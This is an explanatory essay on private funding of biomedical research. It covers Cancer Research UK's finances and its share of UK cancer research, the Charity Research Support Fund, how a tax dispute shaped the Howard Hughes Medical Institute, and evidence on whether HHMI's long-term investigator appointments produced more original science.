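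## Cancer Research UK and research paid for by public donations

Cancer Research UK is a British charity that spends more than £400 million a year on cancer research and has to raise almost all of that money year by year. In March 2025 it held £320 million in reserve, about five months' spending, according to its *Outsmarting cancer Annual report and accounts 2024/25* (2025). By comparison, Wellcome's endowment would last about 20 years. Yet Cancer Research UK pays for nearly half of the cancer research that British charities and public bodies fund directly, so a private funder can stay important in a mature field without a large endowment.

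Cancer Research UK began in 2002 with the merger of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund and the Cancer Research Campaign. The Fund, founded in 1902, was older than the Medical Research Council and ran its own laboratories. The Campaign, founded in 1923, mostly gave grants to scientists in universities and hospitals. Both relied on donations, often from the same people. The merged charity traces its work back to the Fund, and its *Annual report and accounts 2021/22* (2022) has a chapter on "20 years of Cancer Research UK, 120 years of life-saving discoveries". The charity still funds research in both ways, with core funding for four institutes and grants to researchers elsewhere.

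### Wills, donors and shops

Cancer Research UK raised £696 million in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*. Of this, £483 million came from fundraising, £140 million from trading, £65 million from licensing its discoveries and £8 million from investments and other income.

Legacies, or gifts in wills, are Cancer Research UK's largest single source of income. They brought in £288 million in 2024/25, nearly 40 percent of that year's record income of £735 million. Civil Society's *Record income at Cancer Research UK, as legacies rise by £57m* (2025) attributes most of the growth in income to them. Part of the rise was money arriving sooner, because the courts had begun to process wills faster.

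The charity's shops contribute almost nothing to research, although they are its most visible part. Trading cost £141 million in 2025/26, £1 million more than it brought in, though the costs included a programme to make it more profitable. The previous year, it made a profit of £3 million.

Fundraising is expensive too. The charity spent £140 million on it in 2025/26, and 75p of every £1 donated was left for its work on cancer. The charity also has to replace licensing income as patents expire. Sales royalties from two cancer drugs it helped develop, abiraterone and olaparib, are falling, while those from a newer one, capivasertib, are growing.

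Cancer Research UK spent £416 million on research in 2025/26, £13 million more than the year before. Of this, £185 million went to projects on particular cancers, £88 million to basic biology and £87 million to work relevant to all cancers, including infrastructure. Most of the rest paid for administration and for turning discoveries into products. Overall, the charity spent £59 million more than its income, a planned deficit that let it put some of its reserves into research and future growth, according to its *2025/26 in review* (2026).

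### About half of what?

Charities paid for £321 million of the £469 million that went directly to cancer research in the UK in 2022, or 68 percent, according to an analysis by the UK Clinical Research Collaboration. Cancer Research UK alone paid £223 million, or 48 percent, down from 63 percent in 2014. The 2015 merger of its London institute with a Medical Research Council institute explains a small part of the drop, because the analysis counts the resulting Francis Crick Institute separately. The Crick paid for only 3.3 percent of cancer research in 2022.

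The £469 million leaves out a great deal:

- **Companies' research.** British businesses spent about £5 billion on health research. If they put the same proportion into cancer as charities and public bodies do, Cancer Research UK's share of the whole would be about 17 percent. Drug companies may well put in more, which would make its share smaller.
- **Infrastructure and other indirect support.** This came to £1.38 billion across all diseases, and includes some of what Cancer Research UK spends on its own institutes. A minister told the House of Lords that the government had put almost £122 million into cancer research in 2022–23 through the health department's research institute, according to Hansard (2024). That is far more than the £48 million that the Collaboration credits to all four of the UK's health departments, and infrastructure is probably the main reason.
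- **Block grants to universities.** These pay for permanent academic staff and buildings, including those that cancer researchers use.
- **Research with no particular disease in view.** A quarter of direct spending falls into this category, and some of it will turn out to be useful against cancer.

Other common sources have the same gap. The National Cancer Research Institute, a partnership of charities and government funders, collected data on what it calls "non-industry" spending. The Charity Commission's entry for the institute carries a May 2026 notice that the Commission would dissolve the institute after three months unless someone showed cause not to.

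Across all medical research, charities made 36 percent of direct awards from public and charitable funders in 2022. Members of the Association of Medical Research Charities (AMRC) spent £1.55 billion on research in 2021, equal to about 15 percent of all spending on British health research, including spending by companies. The 147 members that funded research in 2025 paid the salaries of more than 27,000 researchers, according to AMRC (2026).

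American charities have a much smaller role. The comparable figure from CSPO, for foundations in 2007, was just over 4 percent. The real gap is probably smaller than 15 to 4, because the American figure covers only foundations and the British one includes some spending abroad. The leading funders of cancer research show the same contrast. Cancer Research UK's chair calls it the world's largest "non-commercial, non-governmental" funder of cancer research. That description excludes the US National Cancer Institute, a government agency with a budget more than ten times larger.

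Cancer Research UK and the US National Cancer Institute founded Cancer Grand Challenges, which pays international teams to work on difficult questions about cancer. In 2024/25 Cancer Research UK counted more than £350 million in additional money from its partnerships with other funders. This is some evidence that the charity can set the research agenda, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that a partner such as the National Cancer Institute would have spent its money on cancer anyway. The charity may have changed which cancer projects the institute chose.

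### What happens to a £100,000 grant

British charities generally pay the direct costs of a project, such as a researcher's salary and laboratory supplies, and leave the university to cover the indirect costs. In 2006 the government set up the Charity Research Support Fund to help English universities with these. The fund began at £135.5 million a year, with an ambition of £270 million by 2010–11, according to *Defeating cancer together* by the Institute of Cancer Research in London, which receives money from the fund and campaigns for it to grow. The fund is still below that target. Research England, the government body that distributes it, lists £219 million for 2025/26 and £223 million for 2026/27.

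Suppose a charity gives an English university £100,000. The ICR calculates that the fund now pays about 18p for each £1 of charity income, so the university can expect £18,000. The full indirect cost varies by project, but the example below assumes it is 28 percent of the total, as in NIH grants, which would add about £39,000. The last column uses the rate of 33p per £1 that the ICR wants the government to restore.

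| Who pays | At 18p per £1 | At 33p per £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Charity Research Support Fund | £18,000 | £33,000 |
| University | £21,000 | £6,000 |
| Full cost | £139,000 | £139,000 |

The £18,000 also arrives gradually, because each university's share depends on its average charity income over four years, according to UKRI's *QR charity support fund technical guide*. A grant spent within a single year would therefore bring in about £4,500 a year for four years. Universities in inner London get 12 percent more per pound of charity income than those outside the capital.

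The fund's budget doesn't grow when a charity awards a new grant, so the £18,000 comes out of what other universities would have received. If charities everywhere gave more, the rate per pound would fall, and universities could be left with a larger bill. Charities also help decide which universities get £219 million of public money, though none of it passes through their accounts.

The ICR complains that three institutions take 44 percent of the fund and leave 112 to share the rest. The formula produces this split because those three bring in a similar share of the charity income. Restoring the 33p rate would cost another £176 million a year, according to the ICR's *Create a sustainable funding model for research in universities*. As a cheaper alternative, the ICR proposes capping the income that counts, which would raise the allocations of the other 112 institutions by 80 percent. The ICR,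 which received £8.7 million, is presumably among those 112.

Ministers have not promised either. In December 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, called the fund "an important mechanism" and said a wider review of university research funding was assessing how well it worked, according to Parallel Parliament's *Charity Research Support Fund* (2025). In its guidance for 2026–27, DSIT (2026), the government's science department, told Research England to continue that review.

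### The fall in 2020

The pandemic closed the charity's shops and stopped its fundraising events. Trading brought in £48 million in 2020/21, compared with £111 million a year later, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history CANCER RESEARCH UK*. Donations and legacies changed much less, from £415 million to £427 million, perhaps because most people whose legacies arrived during the pandemic had written their wills long before. Income from donations and legacies then rose to £490 million in 2022/23.

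Charities' direct awards for health research fell by £208 million in real terms, or about 17 percent, between 2018 and 2022. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration attributes this to lost donations, but they can't explain all of it, because £114 million of the fall came from Wellcome, which doesn't rely on donations. The other charities together cut their awards by about £94 million, or 15 percent.

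Total direct spending on cancer research fell by £54 million in real terms, or about a tenth. The Collaboration also suggests that the pandemic hurt cancer research disproportionately because charities pay for most of it, but public funders must have cut their cancer research more steeply than charities did. Charities' share of the spending rose from 66 percent in 2018, according to Brain Tumour Research's *New report into the UK's funding for health research*, to 68 percent in 2022. Public funders spent more on health research overall in those years, a good deal of it on COVID-19.

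Cancer Research UK planned cautiously afterwards. It promised to spend at least £1.5 billion on research over the five years to March 2026, or £300 million a year, and spent over £400 million in each of the last two. But it remains exposed to another bad year. It commits money to projects for up to five years, and in March 2025 it owed £295 million in grants within 12 months, nearly as much as its reserves. It has since lowered its reserves target from between three and five months' spending to a minimum of three, so that more can go to research. If income fell severely, it would first cut spending, possibly by "revising future grant commitments". An endowed funder can also lose a lot of money in a bad year, but it can wait far longer before it has to cut scientists' funding.

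### Which diseases attract donations

Donors choose causes for many reasons, including a relative's illness, and are not expected to compare disease burdens first. Burden is usually measured in disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Cancer causes 17.6 percent of the British total and received 16.8 percent of direct research spending in 2022, which the UK Clinical Research Collaboration considers comparable. But a quarter of all direct spending was not aimed at a particular disease, and cancer received 22 percent of the rest.

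The table leaves out the general research and separates charities from the state, using the Collaboration's data.

| Disease group | Share of burden, 2019 (%) | Share of charities' spending, 2022 (%) | Share of state spending, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 18 | 41 | 11 |
| Heart disease, stroke and blood | 13 | 14 | 7 |
| Mental health | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Neurological | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Musculoskeletal | 8 | 2 | 3 |
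| Respiratory | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Digestive and oral | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Infection | 4 | 14 | 24 |

Charities spent £321 million on cancer and £6 million on respiratory disease. Cancer received about 50 times as much, though its burden is less than three times as large. The imbalance may be even larger among charities that depend on donors, because these figures include Wellcome, which can choose subjects without considering what the public will donate to.

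State funders partly make up for this by spending proportionally less on cancer. But they also spend less than the burden would suggest on lung, joint and digestive diseases, where charities spend hardly anything, so the state's lower spending on cancer doesn't necessarily mean that charities have crowded it out. Infection takes up so much of the public budget that most other diseases look underfunded by comparison.

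Within cancer research, popularity seems to matter less. Cancer Research UK spent £29 million on bowel cancer in 2024/25 and £16 million each on breast cancer, lung cancer and leukaemia. Lung cancer kills more people in Britain than any other cancer, so its share looks low. But more than half the charity's research budget was not tied to any one type of cancer. A donor moved by one type may therefore pay for basic biology that helps with several. A charity devoted to a single type would find this harder to arrange.

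The Collaboration defends the present pattern in its analysis. This is close to a reply from the charities, since Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and the Association of Medical Research Charities all sit on the forum that oversaw the analysis. The Collaboration points out that a disease's burden doesn't determine what research costs or whether scientists have a promising idea to pursue. Some fields have too few trained researchers to use more money well. Discoveries often help with diseases other than the one they began with, and a country may reasonably study infections that do most of their harm abroad.

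These are good reasons not to match spending to burden exactly, but they hardly justify a gap as wide as the one between cancer and lung disease. The shortage of respiratory researchers could result from decades of low funding. The forum also lists "fund-raising potential" among the influences on spending, which is the critics' point. The better defence of the cancer charities is that their donors might not have given the same money to lung research, or to any research. In that case the £321 million is mostly a gain, and the state and the endowed foundations should correct the imbalance, because they can choose which diseases to fund.

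## How a tax dispute shaped the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is an American charity that employs scientists in laboratories at universities and hospitals around the country, whereas most funders would give them grants. In 2014 it supported about 350 of them, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. Like the Wellcome Trust, HHMI owned a single company for decades and became a major funder after selling it. Tax law was a major factor in the sale and is part of the reason HHMI puts scientists on its own payroll.

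### A charity that owned a defence company

Howard Hughes was an aviator, film producer and industrialist who had inherited the Hughes Tool Company, which made oil drills. Wernick's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* traces Hughes's interest in medical research to a will he wrote in 1925. In 1951 he began paying the salaries of six research fellows himself.

He founded the institute two years later for more urgent reasons. Hughes Tool also made aircraft parts for the military, and its senior staff were threatening to resign because Hughes would not make important decisions or let them make any. In September 1953 the Air Force Secretary, Harold Talbott, threatened to cancel the company's contracts and gave Hughes 90 days to fix the problems. On the 90th day, according to Brinkley's *The Richest*, a 1986 New York Times article, Hughes created Hughes Aircraft, which took over the military business,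 and HHMI, which received all of the new company's shares.

Hughes kept control of the company because he was the institute's only trustee. He also got much of the money back. HHMI started with no other endowment and owed Hughes Tool $18 million. CAFE, a podcast publisher, describes a related deal in which Hughes Tool transferred $74 million of assets to HHMI, including industrial properties that HHMI rented to Hughes Aircraft. Hughes Aircraft therefore earned money from the military and paid some of it to HHMI. For ten years, HHMI had to pass most of that income to Hughes Tool, and in effect to Hughes.

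HHMI had little money left for research. It spent less than $45,000 on research in 1954, less than $5 million in total by the end of 1963, and about $63 million in the 23 years before Hughes died.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) refused HHMI tax exemption in 1955, calling it "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income". The IRS granted the exemption in 1957 for no apparent reason. Less than three months earlier, Hughes had lent Vice President Richard Nixon's brother $205,000, interest-free. The timing is suspicious, but neither Brinkley nor CAFE offers direct evidence of a bargain.

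### Patman and the 1969 law

Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas, began publishing reports on tax-exempt organisations in 1962. He studied 534 of them and paid particular attention to HHMI, whose dealings with the Hughes companies he called a "ring-around-rosey". His main legal argument was that HHMI did not deserve its exemption because its real business was managing Hughes Aircraft. Some of his other charges were weaker. For example, he accused HHMI of running up a $750,000 public relations bill, but the firm involved said the bill was for Hughes Tool.

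Patman wanted to limit the life of tax-exempt organisations to 25 years. Congress never imposed this limit, but his campaign pushed the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury's 1965 report cleared most foundations but confirmed some of the abuses, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*. The report's proposals became the basis of the Tax Reform Act of 1969. HHMI was only one of the scandals behind the Act. Congress was also angry that the Ford Foundation had given grants to former aides of Robert Kennedy, and that 21 people with incomes of over $1 million had paid no tax in 1967.

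The Act separated private foundations, which typically have one or a few donors, from public charities, and gave private foundations much stricter rules. HHMI would have had difficulty following at least three of those rules.

| Rule for private foundations | HHMI's position |
|---|---|
| Pay out a minimum each year (now 5 percent of assets) | Spent about $4 million in 1975, while its company had sales of over $1 billion |
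| Do not hold a controlling share of a business | Owned all of Hughes Aircraft |
| Do not make deals that benefit donors or other insiders | Had a founder and sole trustee who also owned Hughes Tool |

The Treasury had proposed barring foundations from owning more than 20 percent of the shares of any company whose business was unrelated to the foundation's purpose. A foundation in HHMI's position would have had to sell most of its only asset. The ban on insider deals would also have mattered, since Brinkley reports that Hughes tried and failed in the late 1960s to make HHMI cover Hughes Tool's losses.

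HHMI lobbied the IRS and the Nixon White House for $36 million in exemptions under the new law. In 1969 and 1970 Hughes also gave $100,000 to a close friend of Nixon, which Watergate investigators later treated as an illegal campaign contribution.

### The medical research organization

HHMI's best protection was to qualify as a medical research organization, which would exempt it from the private foundation rules. This tax category covers charities that conduct medical research themselves together with hospitals. It is older than the 1969 Act. An early edition of the *Code of Federal Regulations* applies it to tax years beginning after 1955, when its purpose was to let donors deduct larger gifts.

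As the Internal Revenue Service (2014) defines it, a medical research organization must engage directly in the "continuous active conduct" of medical research. It can show this in either of two ways:

- It uses more than half of its assets for research, as an organisation would if it owned mainly laboratories.
- It spends at least 3.5 percent of the market value of its endowment on research, either in the previous year or on average over the previous four.

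Nearly all of HHMI's wealth was in company shares, so only the spending test was realistic. Grants for other people's research do not count towards the 3.5 percent. A charity with a $1 billion endowment would have to spend $35 million a year. If it gave the whole amount to universities as grants, none of it would count, but if it hired the same scientists and paid for their laboratories, it would meet the spending test. It would also have to work closely with a hospital, normally by using space in or next to one. According to The Harvard Crimson (1981), HHMI was funding about 60 researchers at 11 university hospitals that year, and eight of the researchers were on the faculty of Harvard Medical School.

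One of the worked examples in the regulation closely resembles HHMI. In it, an organisation called M employs researchers in laboratories set aside for it within various hospitals. M owns all the stock of one company, worth about $100 million, which makes up almost all its wealth. The company pays M dividends of $3.3 million a year, and M spends all of it on research. M fails the test because this is only about 3.3 percent of the stock's value, and the test requires 3.5 percent.

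M could pass only by receiving larger dividends from the company or by selling shares. The spending test can therefore have much the same effect as the limit on owning companies, even though that limit does not apply to medical research organizations. A charity can keep a whole company as its only asset if the company pays enough in dividends, but growing businesses often prefer to reinvest their profits.

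HHMI was probably much further from passing than M. Its $4 million of spending in 1975 would have met the test only if Hughes Aircraft had been worth less than about $115 million, a low price for a company with annual sales of over $1 billion. In 1982 HHMI spent $39 million, enough to pass if the company was worth no more than $1.1 billion, but its sales had reached $4.4 billion. Hughes Aircraft's shares had no market price, so nobody could say exactly how far short HHMI fell, and HHMI and the IRS argued for more than a decade about what the company was worth. They also disagreed about whether HHMI's laboratories at MIT and Caltech should count, since neither university had a hospital.

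### A charity without a trustee

Hughes died in 1976 without naming a successor as trustee. Whoever took control of HHMI would also control Hughes Aircraft, which had 64,300 employees by 1982.

HHMI's executive committee claimed that power on the basis of one sentence in the bylaws. *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1984) explains why this claim was doubtful. In 1968, without telling Hughes, the committee had adopted bylaws that let it choose the next trustees if he did not. He was furious when he found out, and in 1970 he had the bylaws revoked. But new Treasury rules required HHMI to guarantee that it would spend contributions within five years, so it soon needed bylaws again. The disputed sentence was in the 1971 version, and the court had to decide whether Hughes had approved it. This was hard to establish because he had given most of his instructions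 orally through a few personal aides.

Delaware's attorney general sued in 1978, because HHMI was a Delaware corporation and he was responsible for protecting charities. In January 1984 the judge let the attorney general and the institute choose four trustees each, and those eight would choose a ninth. The new board included the president of the University of Chicago and a former chairman of the chemical company DuPont. It appointed one of its members, Donald Fredrickson, a former director of NIH, as HHMI's first full-time president.

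The lawsuit had already helped researchers. HHMI's spending rose from $18 million in 1981 to $56 million in 1983, partly because its officers hoped to impress the judge.

### The sale and the settlement

The new trustees sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors, the highest bidder, for $5.2 billion in December 1985. Brinkley writes that pressure from the IRS had left them little choice. The sale settled the dispute over the company's value, and at that price the 3.5 percent test came to $182 million a year. To keep the company and still pass the test, HHMI would have needed annual dividends equal to about 4 percent of the company's 1982 sales. *NIH Must Meet the Hughes Challenge*, a 1987 opinion piece by Panem, gives HHMI's assets as $45.2 billion, evidently a misprint.

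HHMI still had to settle its past underspending and its legal status. In The Scientist's *Donald Fredrickson*, Fredrickson said, "We don't want to be a private foundation," but he wanted the IRS to explain what a medical research organization could and could not do.

HHMI and the IRS reached an agreement in March 1987. HHMI paid the federal government $35 million, about 0.7 percent of what it had received for Hughes Aircraft, and promised to spend an extra $500 million over ten years. Greene, in *HHMI to Boost, Broaden Spending on Research*, describes this as $50 million a year on top of the $200 million HHMI was already spending on medical research. Wernick describes it as an addition to the required 3.5 percent, which comes to nearly the same thing.

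The agreement also allowed HHMI, for the first time, to give education grants and to pay fellowships to researchers it did not employ. HHMI seems to have had broad freedom in how it spent the extra money. George Thorn, who chaired the trustees, said it could spend all of it "toward areas we're interested in funding". HHMI chose science education as its main new area, and between 1988 and 1999 it awarded more than $425 million to colleges and universities for undergraduate biology. Wernick calls its education grants the largest private programme of their kind in American history, and HHMI might never have started the programme without the settlement.

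These terms were reasonable for the public and very good for HHMI. The $250 million a year in spending was 4.8 percent of the sale price, close to the 5 percent required of a private foundation, so for ten years HHMI gave up most of the financial advantage of its tax category. After that it could go back to the 3.5 percent minimum, and it never had to pay the tax that Hughes had avoided in the 1950s.

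### Taxes or scientific strategy?

Hughes can't have got the original idea from tax law, because there was no tax category for medical research organizations when the first six fellows started in 1951. After a plane crash in 1946, he took advice from Alan Gregg of the Rockefeller Foundation, who urged him to work through university medical schools instead of distributing grants. The Philanthropy Roundtable quotes an early description of the institute as having its own laboratories and being "not a general program of giving money away".

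But the early institute did not always follow this model. Brinkley reports that Thorn and his fellow advisers spent much of its small income on cash grants to a few dozen investigators recommended by colleagues and friends. Under the tax rules after 1969, an HHMI that mainly gave grants would probably have become a private foundation and had to sell most of Hughes Aircraft.

The tax rules explain less about where the scientists worked. A single large laboratory beside a hospital would also have qualified, and might have suited Hughes better. Thorn recalled that Hughes wanted "just a big building with scientists in it", with a golf course and a pool. HHMI made a strategic choice to spread its scientists across many universities, and its managers had a good argument for it. In their report to the trustees, *In Defense of Washington*, they wrote that HHMI depended on universities that were already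 excellent, so it could not exist in its present form without federal support for academic science.

In *Interview with Dr. Donald S. Fredrickson* (Strickland, 1986), Fredrickson also gave scientific reasons when asked about HHMI's role. He said that modern biology needed teams and expensive equipment, and that HHMI could consider a whole institution's needs in a way that NIH could not. He also wanted to bring medical schools closer to the rest of their universities. These are reasons to choose scientists carefully and invest in their institutions. A funder could do both through large, flexible grants to universities, so these reasons don't explain why HHMI had to employ the scientists.

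Employing its own investigators caused HHMI some problems. At Yale, they had better laboratories than their neighbours, and some did not have faculty identity cards. The dean of the medical school called their laboratory "an island of luxury". HHMI had to work hard to repair its relationship with Yale before the two could agree on a $30 million research centre.

By the late 1990s HHMI seems to have funded its own investigators by preference, not just to meet the tax test. It was spending nearly $500 million a year on them from an endowment of nearly $12 billion, while the test required about $420 million. Some of the difference may have been a safety margin, but HHMI could have put at least part of it into grants for outside researchers.

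The tax category therefore seems to have turned a loose preference into a fixed policy. Without it, HHMI would probably still have supported selected scientists at leading universities, but it might have employed some and given grants to others, as Cancer Research UK does.

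## The Howard Hughes investigators and what long-term funding achieved

HHMI hires established biologists for seven years at a time, pays for their laboratories and lets them choose what to study. Tax law gave it a reason to employ scientists instead of giving them grants, but the long terms and the freedom were its own choices. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, estimated that the programme nearly doubled the number of very highly cited papers its scientists published. That would be impressive for a funder that spends a few percent of what NIH does, but the economists could not fully separate the effect of the funding from the talent of the people HHMI picked.

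### How the programme works

HHMI pays its investigators' salaries, but they keep their university posts and laboratories. Candidates must have held an independent faculty position for at least seven years. In 2024 HHMI chose 26 investigators from almost 1,000 applicants and promised each about $11 million over seven years, according to MIT. They joined more than 250 existing investigators, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

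The sum has grown with each recent round. The 19 scientists chosen in 2018 received roughly $8 million each, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. *How a Massive Science Funder Gives Biomedical Researchers Leeway to Work* reports $9 million each for the 33 chosen in 2021.

HHMI can renew an appointment any number of times. If it decides not to renew, it supports the scientist for two more years, according to HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). It also pays the host university for laboratory space and some services, costs that British charities usually leave to universities.

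Renewal depends on a review. In the period that Azoulay and colleagues studied, investigators submitted their five best papers from the previous five years and a short plan for the next five, then defended their work before a panel of leading scientists from outside HHMI. Investigators published 29 papers on average in their first five years but could submit only five, so they gained little by publishing many minor ones.

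NIH's standard grant, the R01, works differently. The table combines the study's description of both funders with HHMI's current terms.

| | NIH project grant (R01) | HHMI investigator |
|---|---|---|
| What the money is for | One project, with planned experiments | Whatever the scientist decides to study |
| Length | Usually three to five years | Seven years |
| Money per year | $225,000 on average in 2007 | About $1.6 million from 2024 |
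| What reviewers look for | Preliminary results and a detailed plan | A few important papers and a short plan |
| If the funder does not renew | The money stops | Two more years of support |

The difference in money is smaller than it looks. The NIH figure is 17 years older and leaves out indirect costs, the HHMI figure includes the scientist's salary, and a scientist can hold more than one R01.

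NIH grants can also be more flexible in practice than on paper. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, of the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH gave him the grant, and he put almost all his effort into the third project anyway. It succeeded, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting technique in 2007.

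Azoulay and colleagues use the story to show how cautious NIH's reviewers can be, but NIH money still paid for the discovery. The main difference between NIH and HHMI funding was the risk to Capecchi. He expected to lose his NIH funding if he had no strong results when his grant came up for renewal. An HHMI investigator would have had more time, and two further years of support after a failed review.

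### One fortieth of NIH's spending

HHMI has never come close to being the largest funder of American biomedical research. In the year to August 2024 it spent $807 million on medical research. NIH awarded $33 billion in fiscal 2024, about 41 times as much.

The ratio was almost the same in 2007, when HHMI committed nearly $700 million a year and NIH had a budget of $28.4 billion. But the 2007 NIH figure covers its whole budget, while the 2024 figure covers only the money it awarded, so HHMI's share has fallen a little when measured the same way in both years.

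HHMI matters more in the fields it prefers, mainly cell and molecular biology, neuroscience, immunology and biochemistry. In 2007 it also spent more than the biology programme of the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of non-medical science. Even so, a biologist whom HHMI turns down can apply to NIH, so HHMI's share of funding should be calculated from a total that includes NIH's money.

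HHMI also has less uncommitted money than its $27.6 billion in net assets might suggest. Most of its spending goes to programmes with long-term commitments, and the 26 investigators chosen in 2024 alone will cost about $41 million a year for seven years. These scientists can abandon one project and start another without asking anyone, so HHMI can influence biology by choosing whom to fund, but it gives up most of its say over the questions they study.

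### Comparing investigators with prize winners

Azoulay and two colleagues wanted to test a theory about how to pay people for original work. One of them, Manso, had argued in an earlier paper that a funder who wants people to explore should tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give useful feedback along the way. A researcher who must show results quickly will sensibly stick to methods that already work.

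HHMI's renewal decisions fitted the theory quite well. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remainder at the second. An investigator's recent papers had no clear effect on the first decision but a large effect on the second.

The economists compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes from private charities such as Pew and Searle. The prizes were small and could not be renewed, so the winners relied mainly on NIH funding.

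HHMI's investigators were already ahead when it appointed them. They had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1 percent by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. The economists dealt with this in three steps:

1. They estimated each scientist's chance of becoming an HHMI investigator from their field, sex, degree, career stage, NIH funding and earlier papers.
2. They dropped four investigators whose records no prize winner could match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled investigators. One with an estimated 50 percent chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance.
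3. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. Any fixed difference between the groups, such as greater natural ability, should then cancel out.

The study measured success by counting how many of a scientist's papers ranked among the most cited life science papers published the same year. A paper from 1990, for example, needed 94 citations to reach the top 5 percent. The ranges in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

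| Papers counted | Estimated effect of appointment | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +39% | +13% to +73% |
| Top 25% by citations | +31% | +5% to +63% |
| Top 5% | +55% | +13% to +113% |
| Top 1% | +97% | +23% to +215% |

The top 1 percent result attracts the most attention but is the least precise. Its range overlaps so much with the others that the gap between 39 and 97 percent could be partly chance. However, the economists tried five methods, and all five gave a larger effect for the top 1 percent than for papers in general. The smallest estimate for the top 1 percent was 44 percent.

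The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that judged the programme after three years would therefore have concluded that it had no effect.

The investigators also failed more often, producing about a third more "flops" than the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues defined a flop as a paper that was cited less, relative to others from its year, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before appointment. The economists took the extra flops as evidence of greater risk-taking, because a committee that merely picked future stars would have no reason to pick people who would fail more.

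This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the investigators published more papers of every kind. In one of the study's methods, appointment raised total output by about 26 percent and flops by about 31 percent, so the proportion of papers that flopped hardly changed.

Changes of topic are better evidence of exploration. Biomedical papers carry standard subject keywords, which the economists compared before and after appointment. Among the investigators, 8.5 percent of later keywords had appeared in their earlier papers, compared with 10.4 percent among the prize winners. Investigators also used slightly newer keywords, and a wider range of journals cited their work. These differences are all in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small, and both groups changed topics a great deal.

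### Talent, money or freedom?

HHMI's judges may have recognised promise that the economists could not measure. In the second stage of selection, the judges looked closely at each candidate's plans for future research, while the economists had only past papers, grants and biographical facts. If the judges favoured people who were about to try something new, they might have done so without HHMI. Comparing changes over time doesn't solve this problem, because it removes only differences that stay constant.

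Azoulay and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. They reply that similar committees, often with some of the same members, had chosen the prize winners, and that the two groups' work looked equally novel before the appointments. But HHMI's judges had several more years of work to assess than the prize committees, which chose people at the very start of their careers.

Another possibility is that adventurous scientists sought out HHMI. This was unlikely in the 1990s, because universities nominated the candidates and had only a few places each. It is more likely today, because scientists now apply directly.

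HHMI's investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. Larger laboratories could explain why they published more papers of every kind, including flops. Laboratory size less easily explains why their most cited papers increased much faster than the rest, unless the extra money paid for better equipment or attracted better people.

The HHMI programme may well have attracted better people. The 73 investigators trained 83 young scientists who later won early-career prizes, or 1.1 each, compared with 90 trained by the 393 prize winners, or 0.2 each. Talented students may have preferred HHMI laboratories, in which case part of the programme's apparent effect came at other laboratories' expense.

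Two other studies narrow the possibilities a little. Jacob and Lefgren found in 2007 that additional NIH grant money had little effect on how often recipients were cited, which suggests that money alone isn't enough. But they studied ordinary NIH applicants, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to HHMI's much more select group. To test whether HHMI's prestige was attracting the citations, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang looked at papers that investigators had published before appointment, which the funding could not have improved. They found that appointment increased citations to those papers only modestly.

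Neither study shows which part of the programme mattered. Investigators received long terms, freedom, expert feedback and a lot of money together, so the 2011 results don't show whether another funder's longer grants would help without the rest. Most of the investigators studied were also close to a tenure decision, while HHMI now requires at least seven years in an independent post. A better test would follow the runners-up. Azoulay and colleagues had no information on them, but with almost 1,000 applicants for 26 places, HHMI must have turned down many scientists nearly as good as the winners.

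The programme probably helped its scientists do more original work, but by less than the headline 97 percent. Part of that figure likely reflects who the scientists were and how much funding they had.

### Imitation and the fear of 1987

Azoulay and colleagues were careful not to recommend that NIH copy HHMI. Detailed feedback takes a lot of leading scientists' time, and its quality might fall in a much larger programme. NIH also has to spread its money across many institutions, and can defend a project to Congress more easily than a bet on a person.

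NIH has nevertheless adopted parts of the approach. Since 2004 its Pioneer Award has given individual scientists five years of funding for unusually bold ideas. Some of its institutes also offer R35 grants, which support a laboratory's general research programme instead of a single project. The Pioneer Award predates the 2011 study, which therefore can't have inspired it. HHMI's example might have inspired it, but so might scientists' frequent complaints that NIH's reviewers were too cautious.

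In 2011 Wellcome introduced investigator awards lasting up to seven years, which it later replaced with other schemes. The Arc Institute, a research organisation founded in California in 2021, resembles HHMI more closely. It gives its core investigators eight years of flexible funding, and they hold posts at nearby universities but work in Arc's own laboratories.

Private donors have set up similar awards in the physical sciences. The Brown Investigator Awards give mid-career physicists and chemists up to $2 million over five years. Per year, that is about a quarter of what HHMI gives. Their founder, Ross Brown, wants recipients to have "stable and secure funding" at a productive point in their careers (Caltech, 2026). Caltech has run the awards since he gave it $400 million in 2023. The Moore Foundation's *Room to take risks* describes a comparable group of experimental physicists.

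These funders may have copied HHMI or reached the same solution independently. Most gave scientists long-term funding and freedom without employing them. This is consistent with the idea that HHMI's tax position shaped its employment policy.

In 1987, when HHMI was growing quickly, Panem asked whether private money would take over the biomedical agenda and whether the public would lose its oversight of research. HHMI's scientists, many of them former stars of NIH's programmes, were already becoming what she called a new elite. But Fredrickson, HHMI's president, told The Scientist that he expected HHMI's spending to grow only a little relative to NIH's.

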